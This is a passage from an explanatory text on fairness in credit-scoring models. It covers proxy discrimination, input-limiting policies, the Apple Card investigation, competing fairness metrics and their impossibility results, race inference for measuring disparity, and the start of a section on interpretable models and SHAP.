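| Borrowers from G | 800 | 200 |
| Borrowers from H | 200 | 800 |
| Defaults by G | 96 | 24 |
| Defaults by H | 12 | 48 |
| Overall default rate | 10.8% | 7.2% |

The model has to give everyone in a postcode the same score, and the score that best fits the records is the postcode's default rate. In postcode 1 this is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 6%, or 10.8%. In postcode 2 it is 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 6%, or 7.2%. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 10%, it approves only people in postcode 2, so it approves 20% of G and 80% of H. The adverse impact ratio (AIR), the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the comparison group, is 20/80, or 0.25, compared with 1 if the rates were equal.

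The postcode is a pure proxy for group here, because G defaults at 12% and H at 6% wherever they live. A model that knew each applicant's group would have refused all of G and approved all of H, so leaving group out helped some members of G. It also shifted some of the harm onto the 200 members of H in postcode 1, whom the lender now refuses because of their neighbours' records.

The average score is 10.08% for G and 7.92% for H, a gap of 2.16 points, compared with six points in the records. When features matter only as proxies, the share of the recorded gap that remains in the scores equals the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain, which is 36% here. But the lender's cutoff happens to fall between the model's two scores, so a gap of about two points in average predicted risk becomes a gap of 60 points in approval rates.

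Statisticians know the mechanism as omitted-variable bias. Let g be 1 for members of G and 0 for members of H, and suppose the best linear prediction of default from a feature x and group g is

default = α + βx + δg + error

If the developer leaves out g, the coefficient on x changes from β to

β + δλ, where λ = Cov(x, g) / Var(x)

Here λ is the slope from a regression of g on x. In the example, x is 1 for postcode 1 and 0 for postcode 2. The postcode has no effect of its own, so β is zero. The group difference δ is six points, and λ is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. The new coefficient is therefore 3.6 points, the difference between 10.8% and 7.2%. With many features, each coefficient changes by δ times that feature's coefficient in a regression of g on all the features.

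A similar formula covers models that do not draw straight lines. If D is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, then

E[D | x] = m_H(x) + P(G | x) × [m_G(x) − m_H(x)]

where m_G(x) and m_H(x) are the default rates of people in each group with features x. The term in square brackets is the difference that group still makes once the features are known. P(G | x) is the probability that someone with those features belongs to G. An algorithm doesn't have to search for race to end up with this product in its scores. It only has to fit the recorded defaults well.

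Group leaks into the scores only if the bracket is nonzero and P(G | x) varies between applicants. If the features already capture everything that makes the groups' default rates differ, the bracket is zero, so group doesn't leak in even if the features reveal it. If the features are unrelated to group, P(G | x) is the same for everyone.

Now suppose that a factory in postcode 1 has closed, and that G and H both default at a rate of 10.8% there and 7.2% in postcode 2. Training produces the same model as before, with the same scores and the same AIR of 0.25, but postcode now predicts default regardless of group. Inspecting the model would not reveal this difference. To find it, someone would have to compare the default rates of G and H within each postcode, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

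### How much loan data reveal about a borrower

Gillis tested how well an algorithm could recover protected characteristics from mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which consist mainly of traditional variables. She removed one characteristic at a time and predicted it from the rest. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the median for the area and 0.90 for marital status.

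The results for race are harder to interpret because Gillis's text and numbers disagree. She concludes that the loan data identify Black borrowers more accurately than their postcode areas do, which would make postcode, the usual example of a proxy, less worrying than the ordinary contents of an application. But the AUCs she reports are 0.79 for the loan data and 0.86 for the postcode areas. Either way, both sources contain a good deal of information about race.

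More data can reduce the problem or make it worse, depending on why the protected characteristic predicts default. Race may be predictive because it correlates with wealth, which the lender cannot see. If so, good data on wealth would shrink the bracket in the formula towards zero, and the model would rely less on proxies. Age may be relevant in itself, since an older borrower is less likely to live long enough to repay a long loan. Gillis imagines a lender that predicts default from customers' Amazon purchases. Data on more purchases would give the algorithm a better estimate of each customer's age, until removing age from the data made little difference.

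Biased labels fit neither description. In the postcode example, the borrowers' finances are already identical, so even perfect financial data would not close the gap. The recorded default rates differ for another reason, and group membership would still predict them.

### Does machine learning mainly reconstruct race?

A model may be able to infer race without predicting much better as a result. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (*Predictably Unequal?*, 2022) tried to measure how much this matters in the US mortgage market. They linked federal mortgage records, which include borrowers' race, to the later payment histories of millions of loans made between 2009 and 2013. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They then predicted default with logistic regression, to represent traditional methods, and with a random forest, which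 averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the main comparison, neither model was given race.

The random forest was more accurate, but it was less likely to lower the estimated risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of white and Asian borrowers. To estimate the effect on borrowers, the researchers put the predictions into a simple mathematical model of a market in which lenders compete and charge for the risk they expect. In this model, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups. It also allowed a few more borrowers to get a loan and slightly reduced the racial gap in approvals.

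A more powerful algorithm could widen the gap in interest rates in two ways. It could capture relationships between finances and default that a simpler model misses, which the researchers call flexibility. Or it could infer a borrower's race from the other features, which they call triangulation.

A flexible model can hurt one group more than another even if race plays no part. Suppose borrowers overall are split evenly between low, medium and high debts, with default rates of 2%, 2% and 8% in both groups, G and H. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 1%, 4% and 7%. A flexible model gets all three right, so borrowers with medium debts look safer than before and everyone else looks riskier. If half of H but a sixth of G have medium debts, most of those who benefit will be in H.

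The First Bank example shows how triangulation could work. A random forest can use the combination of district and bank, but a logistic regression with one coefficient for each cannot, because neither feature is informative alone.

The random forest could have done better because it had reconstructed race or because it was more flexible. To separate these explanations, Fuster and colleagues gave the models each borrower's race. If reconstructing race were the main reason, a logistic regression that included race should have gained much of the same advantage, but it gained little. Most of the improvement in accuracy, and most of the change in interest rates, came from flexibility.

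This is fairly good evidence that machine learning's advantage in mortgage lending does not come from a hidden estimate of race. But a ban on reconstructing race would have left most of the extra disparity in place. The comparison also measures only what machine learning adds to a logistic regression, which can already use single features as proxies, as in the postcode example. The random forest inherits any such effects. The data also contained mostly standard mortgage variables for people whom lenders had approved. A lender with shopping or phone records would give an algorithm much more information from which to infer race.

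### Can removing inputs make a model fair?

Gillis uses the term "the input fallacy" for the belief that a lender can prevent discrimination by controlling what data an algorithm receives. She considers three policies for controlling that data: removing protected characteristics, removing their proxies as well, and allowing only features on an approved list.

Some of her evidence resembles an earlier simulation in Gillis and Spiess (2019), *Big Data and Discrimination*. They simulated which applicants in the Boston mortgage data would default and trained a random forest on 2,000 of them using about 50 variables. They then compared the predicted risks of white, Black and Hispanic applicants in a separate set of 2,000. Much of the difference between groups remained when they removed race from the inputs. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but did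 not eliminate it.

Gillis and Spiess designed the simulation so that race had no direct effect on default. With all the other variables available, reconstructing race would not have improved the algorithm's predictions. Much of the gap must therefore have come from differences in the applicants' circumstances, so it does not prove that the algorithm had worked out each applicant's race. The result is closer to the factory closure than to the original postcode example. The simulation does support their narrower claim that anyone who objects to the disparity itself cannot rely on removing inputs to eliminate it.

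Removing race can even create a disparity. Gillis gives the example of a lender that wants to know applicants' ability, which affects their earnings, but can see only whether they went to college. Suppose that groups G and H each have 100 members, half of them able, with a 4% default rate, and half less able, with a 12% rate. None of the less able members went to college. All the able members of H did, but discrimination in admissions kept out half of the able members of G.

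A model that is not given group membership predicts a 4% risk for everyone who went to college and 10.4% for everyone who did not. Its average prediction is 8.8% for G and 7.2% for H, although 8% of each group will default. A model that is given group membership learns that lacking a degree is a weaker sign of low ability in G. It predicts 9.3% for members of G without a degree and 12% for members of H without one, which brings the average for each group to 8%. Gillis doubts whether US law would let a lender use such a model, since it would probably count as disparate treatment.

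An approved list of features would give regulators more control, but Gillis argues that it could exclude people whom new data might help. A list of traditional features would include the credit score but might omit rent payments, which are often the best evidence that someone without a mortgage or credit card pays on time. The list also wouldn't guarantee a smaller disparity, because traditional features are proxies for race too.

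Some supporters of input limits do not expect them to produce equal outcomes. They think an applicant is entitled to a decision that ignores her race, and that a lender that makes one has followed a fair procedure even if approval rates still differ. Gillis and Spiess accept that removing race might be enough if the purpose of disparate impact law is to expose hidden intentions. It would not be enough if the law also aims to prevent unjustified harm that nobody intended.

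Prince and Schwarcz, whose proposal Gillis discusses, defend stricter limits. They would let insurers use only pre-approved variables, and suggest that companies might have to convince regulators that each one has a causal connection to the outcome. This would probably reduce accuracy, but they argue that putting a narrow idea of efficiency first would defeat the aims of discrimination law. Gillis objects that checking the correlation of one variable at a time misses combinations that act as proxies. Hurley and Adebayo's bill also covers combinations of data points, so this objection applies more to the difficulty of enforcing the bill than to its wording.

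Bartlett and colleagues give the most developed defence in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*. They warn that policies aimed at outputs may permit illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that courts would be unlikely to accept. They propose an Input Accountability Test based on employment discrimination cases. As Gillis explains, the test splits each feature into a part that predicts the legitimate target, such as creditworthiness, and a remainder. If the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic, the test bars the lender from using the feature.

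Gillis objects that even traditional credit features might fail the test, and the postcode example suggests that she is right if the target is recorded default. Little of the variation in where people live is related to who defaults, so removing that part leaves the feature almost unchanged. The remainder correlates strongly with group whether the postcode is a pure proxy or a factory closure makes it relevant to everyone. The test would therefore exclude the postcode in both cases. Some people would welcome that result, but the test would not separate features that predict default only through group from those that predict it for other reasons.

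Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes instead. A regulator would run each lender's model on the same set of hypothetical borrowers, then check whether similar borrowers got similar prices and whether disparities were larger or smaller than under a baseline, such as the lender's previous method. This would catch a joint proxy that nobody had thought to look for, which a review of the list of inputs could miss. However, someone still has to decide which borrowers are similar. The postcode model fails if people with the same finances count as similar wherever they live, but it passes if they must also live in the same postcode, because everyone in a postcode gets the same score. Gillis leaves the exact criteria open because people disagree about what discrimination is, so her proposal postpones the argument about which features are legitimate.

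### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share most property. A co-founder of Apple replied that something similar had happened to him and his wife. Gillis reports that Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, answered that its algorithms "do not know your gender", and uses the reply as an example of the input fallacy.

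The bank's answer could not settle the matter, because a model might infer sex from other information. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed complainants, and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

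The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. The bank could identify the factors behind every decision, such as credit score, income, existing debt or missed payments, and none was unlawful. The analysis of outcomes was stronger evidence about the allegation than these explanations, which would have been weak on their own because a proxy for sex would have appeared in them as an ordinary factor.

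Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit files. In some couples only one partner's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. The department said it was a common misconception that lenders owe such spouses equal terms. It was more critical of the bank's customer service. Customers could not find out the reasons for their limit, and at first they had to wait six months to appeal it. Federal law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused credit. The bank raised both women's limits within days of the complaints and dropped the waiting period. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) cited Goldman Sachs for failures in handling billing disputes on the card, a separate matter from discrimination.

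The department's finding is good evidence that the bank did not treat women worse than men with similar credit files, but it cannot rule out a disparity caused by differences in the files. If couples more often put the mortgage in the husband's name, wives will tend to have thinner files and lower limits, and comparing people with equivalent credit characteristics will not show that disparity. A mortgage record is a mixed proxy, since it contains evidence of how someone handles debt and some information about sex. The department cautioned that its conclusions did not disprove unequal access to credit, and said that credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed to be modernised.

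## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

The New York investigators compared men and women with equivalent credit characteristics and found similar outcomes. If they had compared all the men with all the women, or only the men and women who later repaid, they might have found a gap. Each comparison corresponds to a different fairness metric. When two groups default at different rates, a lender usually can't satisfy all of these metrics at once.

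### One lender, eight metrics

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, G and H. If everyone got a loan, 20% of G and 10% of H would default. The lender's model uses one feature, the number of recent late payments. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that nobody without a recent late payment defaults.

| Recent late payments | Score | Applicants from G | Of whom would default | Applicants from H | Of whom would default |
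|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 360 | 0 | 680 | 0 |
| One | 20% | 400 | 80 | 200 | 40 |
| Two or more | 50% | 240 | 120 | 120 | 60 |

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 25%, which means everyone with two or more late payments. In both groups, half of the people it refuses would have defaulted, and it refuses 60% of those who would have defaulted. Its results on the main metrics are as follows:

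| Metric | Question | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Does the lender approve both groups equally often? | P(approved, given G) = P(approved, given H) | No: 76% and 88% |
| Adverse impact ratio (AIR) | How large is that gap as a ratio? | P(approved, given G) / P(approved, given H) | 0.86 |
| Standardized mean difference (SMD) | How far apart are the groups' average scores? | (average score of G − average score of H) / standard deviation of all scores | 0.54 |
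| Conditional demographic parity | Does the lender approve similar applicants equally often? | P(approved, given G and L) = P(approved, given H and L), where L is a chosen set of characteristics | Yes, if L is the number of late payments |
| Equal opportunity | Do people who would repay have the same chance of approval? | P(approved, given G and would repay) = P(approved, given H and would repay) | No: 85% and 93.3% |
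| Equalized odds | Is this true both of people who would repay and of people who would default? | Equal opportunity, and P(approved, given G and would default) = P(approved, given H and would default) | No: the second condition holds, at 40% each, but the first does not |
| Calibration | Does a score mean the same risk in both groups? | P(default, given G and score s) = P(default, given H and score s) = s, for every s | Yes |
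| Counterfactual fairness | Would an applicant get the same decision if she belonged to the other group? | Decision for her as a member of G = decision for her as a member of H | Unknown |

### Comparing approvals and scores

The AIR is the usual measure in American lending. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from employment testing, an AIR below 0.8 is a warning sign. FinRegLab reports that lenders also commonly use 0.8 as a benchmark, although some may prefer 0.9 internally. The lender in the example would meet the 0.8 benchmark but not the 0.9 one.

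Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the rule is not a legal test for discrimination, and call it crude because it will often flag practices that need no further scrutiny and miss others that do. For example, a lender that approves five of ten applicants from one group and seven of ten from another fails the rule with an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.71, though a difference of two people could easily be chance. Another lender passes with an AIR of 0.92 when it approves 90% of one group and 98% of another, though it refuses members of the first group five times as often.

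The AIR also depends on the cutoff. If the lender in the example refused anyone who scored above 15%, it would approve only people with no late payments, who make up 36% of G and 68% of H. The AIR would fall to 0.53 without any change to the model. FinRegLab saw the same pattern in its credit card data. It set each model's cutoff so that 5% of approved applicants were likely to default, and its ten models then had AIRs between 0.66 and 0.81. With more lenient cutoffs of around 30% to 40%, the AIRs rose to 0.8. These models had not gone through a lender's fair lending review, so production models probably have smaller disparities.

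The SMD compares average scores, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff. In the example, the averages are 20% for G and 10% for H, and the standard deviation of all 2,000 scores is 18.6 points, which gives an SMD of 0.54. According to FinRegLab, a value of 0.5 usually counts as a medium to large disparity, and an acceptable one is closer to 0.2. The same lender therefore passes the four-fifths rule but does badly on the SMD, mainly because the SMD includes the difference between having no late payments and having one, which doesn't affect this lender's approvals. That difference would matter if the lender also used the scores to set interest rates.

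Conditional demographic parity requires parity only among people who are alike in some chosen respect. FinRegLab divided applicants into 32 cells according to whether they were above or below the median on each of the model's five most important features. Average predicted risk differed between minority and other applicants by 9 to 12 percentage points overall, but by only 1 to 3 points within the cells.

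Whether this is reassuring depends on which features L includes. Choosing them means deciding which borrowers count as similar, a question Gillis left open. If L includes every feature the model uses, any model that does not use group membership will pass.

### Metrics that need repayment outcomes

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as improvements on demographic parity. They objected that a lender could achieve demographic parity by approving qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Demographic parity would also rule out a perfect model if the groups defaulted at different rates. A perfect model always satisfies equalized odds, since it approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default.

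The lender in the example violates equal opportunity because it refuses 120 of the 800 good payers in G, or 15%, but only 60 of the 900 in H, or 6.7%. Many researchers call a refused good payer a "false positive" because they treat default as the positive result. Hardt and colleagues treat repayment as the positive result, so in their paper the same mistake is a false negative.

The selective labels problem would make these figures hard for the lender to calculate. If it used only its own repayment records, it would appear to satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, because it approved everyone it has seen repay. It could check calibration for scores of 0% and 20%, but not for 50%. FinRegLab reduced this problem by counting defaults on any credit card, but that still leaves out people with no card. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring* notes that the public data on US mortgage applications contain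 no default outcomes.

These metrics also use the label as ground truth. If some members of G defaulted only because an earlier lender overcharged them, they still count as people a lender would be right to refuse. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome may be unreliable or biased, and advise users to examine it closely.

One practical reason to use demographic parity, the AIR and the SMD is that they need no repayment data. Another is that American regulators and courts have traditionally looked at differences in favourable outcomes rather than in error rates, according to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*. The article warns that a lender choosing among models on error rates alone could get worse results on the traditional measures.

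Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires an account of what causes what. A woman in G might have two late payments, the second only because a prejudiced lender had charged her a higher interest rate. As a member of H she would have had one late payment and got the loan, so the decision is unfair to her. If she would have missed both payments anyway, the decision is fair. The lender's records could be identical in both cases. The standard is also very demanding. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* points out that a prediction fails it if any variable is sensitive to the protected characteristic, and few items in a credit file are likely to be completely unaffected by a person's race or sex.

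### Measuring disparity without recorded race

Every metric in the table requires knowing who belongs to which group, but US lenders generally may not collect data on race except for mortgages. They estimate it instead, usually from names and addresses. FinRegLab did this for its credit card data, using a version of Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s is a person's name and g is the small area where they live. P(r | s) is the share of people with that name who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The sum in the denominator covers all the groups, so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live on a particular block. The probability that someone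 with that surname on that block is Black is (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or about 67%. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, a person's name is unrelated to where they live.

FinRegLab used first names as well as surnames, and addresses from both 2000 and 2010. It started with name-based probabilities from two software packages, and generally assigned a person to a group if that group was the most likely on both and reached at least 80% on one. One of the packages often misclassified Black people with surnames of European origin, such as Washington, as white, so FinRegLab relied on the other package if it gave a probability of at least 80% that the person was Black.

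Errors of this kind can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose the lender in the example wrongly assigns 10% of each group to the other, and that these errors have nothing to do with who gets a loan. Its supposed members of G are then a mixture of 90% from G and 10% from H, and it approves 77.2% of them. It approves 86.8% of its supposed members of H. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 9.6, and the AIR rises from 0.86 to 0.89. In general,

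measured gap = true gap × [P(in G, given classified as G) − P(in G, given classified as H)]

The formula no longer holds if the errors are related to approval, which is likely when the method uses address to infer race. Suppose half of G lives in segregated districts, where the lender approves 66% of them, and the other half lives in mixed districts, where it approves 86%. The method classifies the first half correctly as G but the second half as H. The lender would measure an approval rate of 66% for G and about 87% for H, giving an AIR of 0.76. The true AIR is still 0.86, but the lender appears to fail the four-fifths rule. Excluding people whose race is uncertain would not help, since the remaining members of G would still be those in segregated districts.

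A lender can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group, so that someone with a 60% chance of belonging to G counts as 0.6 of a member. But if the lender approves members of G less often than members of H who have the same name and address, this method understates the gap. Suppose 60 people from G and 40 from H share a surname and a block, and the lender approves 76% of those from G and 88% of those from H. Their combined rate of 80.8% counts towards both groups' averages. A reported AIR can therefore be too high or too low, and it can change when the lender switches to another method of inference, even if its lending stays the same.

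### Why the metrics conflict

The worked example satisfies calibration but not equal opportunity. A better model could reduce the problem, but it will fail at least one of the outcome-based metrics as long as it makes some mistakes and the groups have different default rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why with a simple identity.

Let p be a group's default rate, c the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses, and v the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. Of N applicants, pN would default, and the lender refuses cpN of them. These make up a share v of all refusals, so the lender must also refuse cpN × (1 − v)/v good payers. There are (1 − p)N good payers altogether. Therefore

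share of good payers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

In the example, v is 50% and c is 60% in both groups. For H, with a default rate of 10%, the formula gives 1/9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%. For G, with a default rate of 20%, it gives 1/4 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%. If v and c are the same in both groups but p differs, the share of good payers refused must also differ, unless the lender never refuses a good payer.

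The lender could reduce the share of good payers it refuses in G to 6.7% by refusing only 27% of the defaulters in G, while still refusing 60% of those in H. Or it could require stronger evidence before refusing members of G, so that 69% of those it refused would have defaulted, compared with 50% in H. Either change creates a new inequality between the groups. The problem is smaller when default rates are closer. If G's default rate were 11%, the lender would refuse 7.4% of G's good payers, which is close to 6.7%.

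Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Both claims were correct. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with the property Northpointe described had to produce some difference in error rates between the two groups.

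Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores, which applies before the lender chooses a cutoff. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated in each group.
2. People who will repay have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who will default have the same average score in both groups.

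A credit model can be calibrated in two groups, give repayers the same average score in both, and give defaulters the same average score in both only if the groups have equal default rates or the model predicts every outcome perfectly. For each group, let p be the default rate, x the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its default rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must also be the same, unless x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

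In the example, the scores are calibrated, and defaulters' scores average 38% in both groups. Repayers' scores average 15.5% in G and 6.9% in H, so the second condition fails. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can all hold approximately only if the two groups' default rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including a human loan officer's judgement.

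The conflict also arises with newer metrics that do not use a cutoff. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) compares how prediction errors are distributed between groups, where an error is the distance between a score and the actual outcome. In the worked example, the average error is 24.8 percentage points for G and 12.4 for H, even though the scores are calibrated. Atif and Giudici tested four models on US mortgage data and found unequal errors in all of them. Those data contain no defaults, so the errors are in predicting lenders' refusals, which may themselves have been biased.

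### What each metric would cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of several metrics using 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. They then imagined a lender that broke even on borrowers with an 18% risk of default, and calculated its profit under five policies:

| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
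|---|---|
| A separate cutoff for each race, where 82% of people with that score repay | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cutoff for everyone, Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed this gap. Equal opportunity removed it by definition, and cost the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores were most accurate for white people, and the lender had to give up this extra accuracy by deciding some cases at random.

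Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear such costs, because this gives it a reason to collect better data on groups whose risk it predicts badly. That argument is weaker if the predictions are bad because credit files are thin, as Blattner and Nelson found, since one lender can do little about what other companies report to the credit bureaus.

The percentages are only illustrative. Hardt and colleagues counted defaults on any account because this made the differences between policies easier to see. A score with an 18% risk by that measure carried only about a 2% risk of default on a new loan. Four of the five policies also use different cutoffs for different races, which US law would generally not allow. A lender that instead looked for another model with a smaller disparity might face quite different costs.

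### What a disparity proves

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. They favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cutoff to everyone, so that two people who pose the same risk get the same decision. For example, if a good loan earns $18 and a bad one loses $82, the lender should refuse anyone with a risk of default above 18%, whatever their group.

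Error rates can still differ under this policy because they are averages over everyone on one side of the cutoff, including people far from it. In the worked example, the lender refuses a larger share of good payers in G only because more of them have two late payments. To lower G's rate from 15% to H's 6.7%, it could approve 133 of the 240 people in G with a 50% risk, about half of whom would default. Or it could raise H's rate to 15% by refusing 94 of the 200 people in H with one late payment, while approving everyone in G with the same record. Corbett-Davies and Goel think such adjustments could harm members of both groups.

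Comparing average default rates among approved borrowers can mislead in the same way. The rate is 10.5% for G and 4.5% for H in the example, which might suggest that the lender is more lenient towards G. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) recommends looking only at people whose score is exactly at the threshold t:

P(default, given G and score t) = P(default, given H and score t)

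The riskiest people this lender approves have one late payment, and they default 20% of the time in both groups, so there is no sign of a double standard.

These arguments are convincing if the scores are accurate, but Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration is enough to show that they are. A bank could ignore income and credit history and score people only by neighbourhood. If default rates within each neighbourhood were the same across races, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants in riskier areas.

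Calibration can also worsen inherited bias. In the earlier postcode example, the model's scores understated G's default rate, which may have been high because of past overcharging. Calibrated scores would have led the lender to refuse all of G.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends the use of error rates. She argues that calibration concerns what we should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how we should treat them. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups. In the example, the lender refuses 15% of good payers in G (false positives) and approves 40% of defaulters (false negatives), a ratio of 0.38. For H the ratio is 0.17, so the lender's mistakes fall more heavily on good payers in G. Hellman sees this difference as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the model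 is compounding an earlier injustice, though she does not claim that the difference is itself unfair.

Her distinction between belief and action seems less clear in lending, where a lender's decision follows almost directly from its belief about risk. If scores overstated the risk in one group, lenders would turn down creditworthy people in that group. But her main point still holds despite the objection from Corbett-Davies and Goel, because even if a difference in default rates explains unequal errors, that doesn't show that the difference has an innocent cause.

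*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) examines eleven statistical criteria and concludes that none, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. The argument relies on a thought experiment in which people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In the first room, half of the coins have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Among people who flip tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Yet half of the flips land heads in each room, and nobody could make better or fairer predictions.

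This is a strong argument that unequal error rates do not by themselves make an algorithm unfair. However, credit files, unlike the labels on the coins, are not complete and correct. If G's scores cluster around the average because its members have thin files, the unequal errors come from missing information, and someone might be responsible for that. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden in which she and three colleagues argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hedden allows that violating one of the other criteria may be some evidence of unfairness, so he and Hellman disagree fairly little in practice.

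Part of the dispute is about what entitles one applicant to better treatment than another. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of morally arbitrary traits such as race. If actual repayment justifies better treatment, this principle supports equalized odds. If the risk a lender can estimate from an applicant's file justifies it, the principle supports giving the same decision to everyone with the same accurate score.

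In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. He would rather study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. A loan could rescue someone with a 50% risk of default or trap them in debt, and none of the metrics in the table would distinguish between the two cases.

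Hardt and colleagues agree that meeting or failing their own metrics does not prove a score fair or unfair. They give two imaginary cases. In the first, a lender combines a sound measure of creditworthiness with race, or with a stand-in such as the language someone speaks at home. In the second, the score is simply the applicant's wealth, which determines repayment in the same way for everyone but is distributed unequally between races. They chose the numbers so that scores, races and outcomes have exactly the same statistical relationship in both cases. Calibration could distinguish the postcode that stood in for group from the factory closure, but no metric based only on these three quantities can distinguish the two lenders. Even with all the features, settling the matter requires some assumption about what they mean or what causes what.

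## What explanation methods compute

A fairness metric can show that a model gives one group worse scores than another, but it does not identify the features responsible. To find them, a lender can read the model directly if it is simple enough, or apply a post hoc explanation method to the trained model. Each post hoc method measures a different, narrow aspect of the model's behavior, so two methods can give different results for the same applicant without either being wrong.

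### Models that people can read

The traditional readable model in lending is the scorecard, which divides each feature into ranges and gives a fixed number of points for each range. It is usually a logistic regression on a different scale. The textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* gives the conversion, which in simplified form is

points = offset + (D / ln 2) × log-odds of repayment

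where D is the number of points that doubles the odds. If D is 20, one unit of log-odds is worth about 29 points. The hypothetical credit card applicant described earlier had one late payment, which added 0.6 to her log-odds of default, so it would cost her 17 points. Using 80% of her limits would cost her 35. She could see exactly where she lost points, with no approximation.

Additive models keep a separate contribution for each feature but let it follow a curve or a series of steps. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes one built from about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines. One of its 23 features is an external rating of the applicant. The model adds 0.782 to the risk score if the rating is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if it is below 76 and another 0.768 if it is below 81. It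 then subtracts 1.094 for everyone who has a rating, so a rating of 33 adds 1.799 in total. The four added amounts cannot be negative, so a worse rating never lowers the estimated risk.

*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes two newer designs. An explainable boosting machine fits each feature's curve with boosted trees. Penalised logistic tree regression uses the yes-or-no splits of very small trees as inputs to a logistic regression.

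Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model treats applicants in general, while a local one describes a single decision. A scorecard's table of points serves both purposes, but in other models the two explanations can differ considerably. Late payments might be the most important feature overall but have little to do with the refusal of someone who has always paid on time. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, lenders use global explanations to document their models for regulators and local ones to generate the reasons they give refused applicants.

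### Shapley values and SHAP

Suppose a boosted-tree model uses two features and predicts these risks of default:

| | No late payment | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use | 4% | 8% |
| High card use | 10% | 30% |

Each cell holds a quarter of the applicants, so the average prediction is 13%. An applicant with a late payment and high card use scores 30%, which is 17 points above average. There is no obvious way to divide those 17 points between her two features, because a late payment adds 4 points for people with low card use and 20 for people with high use.

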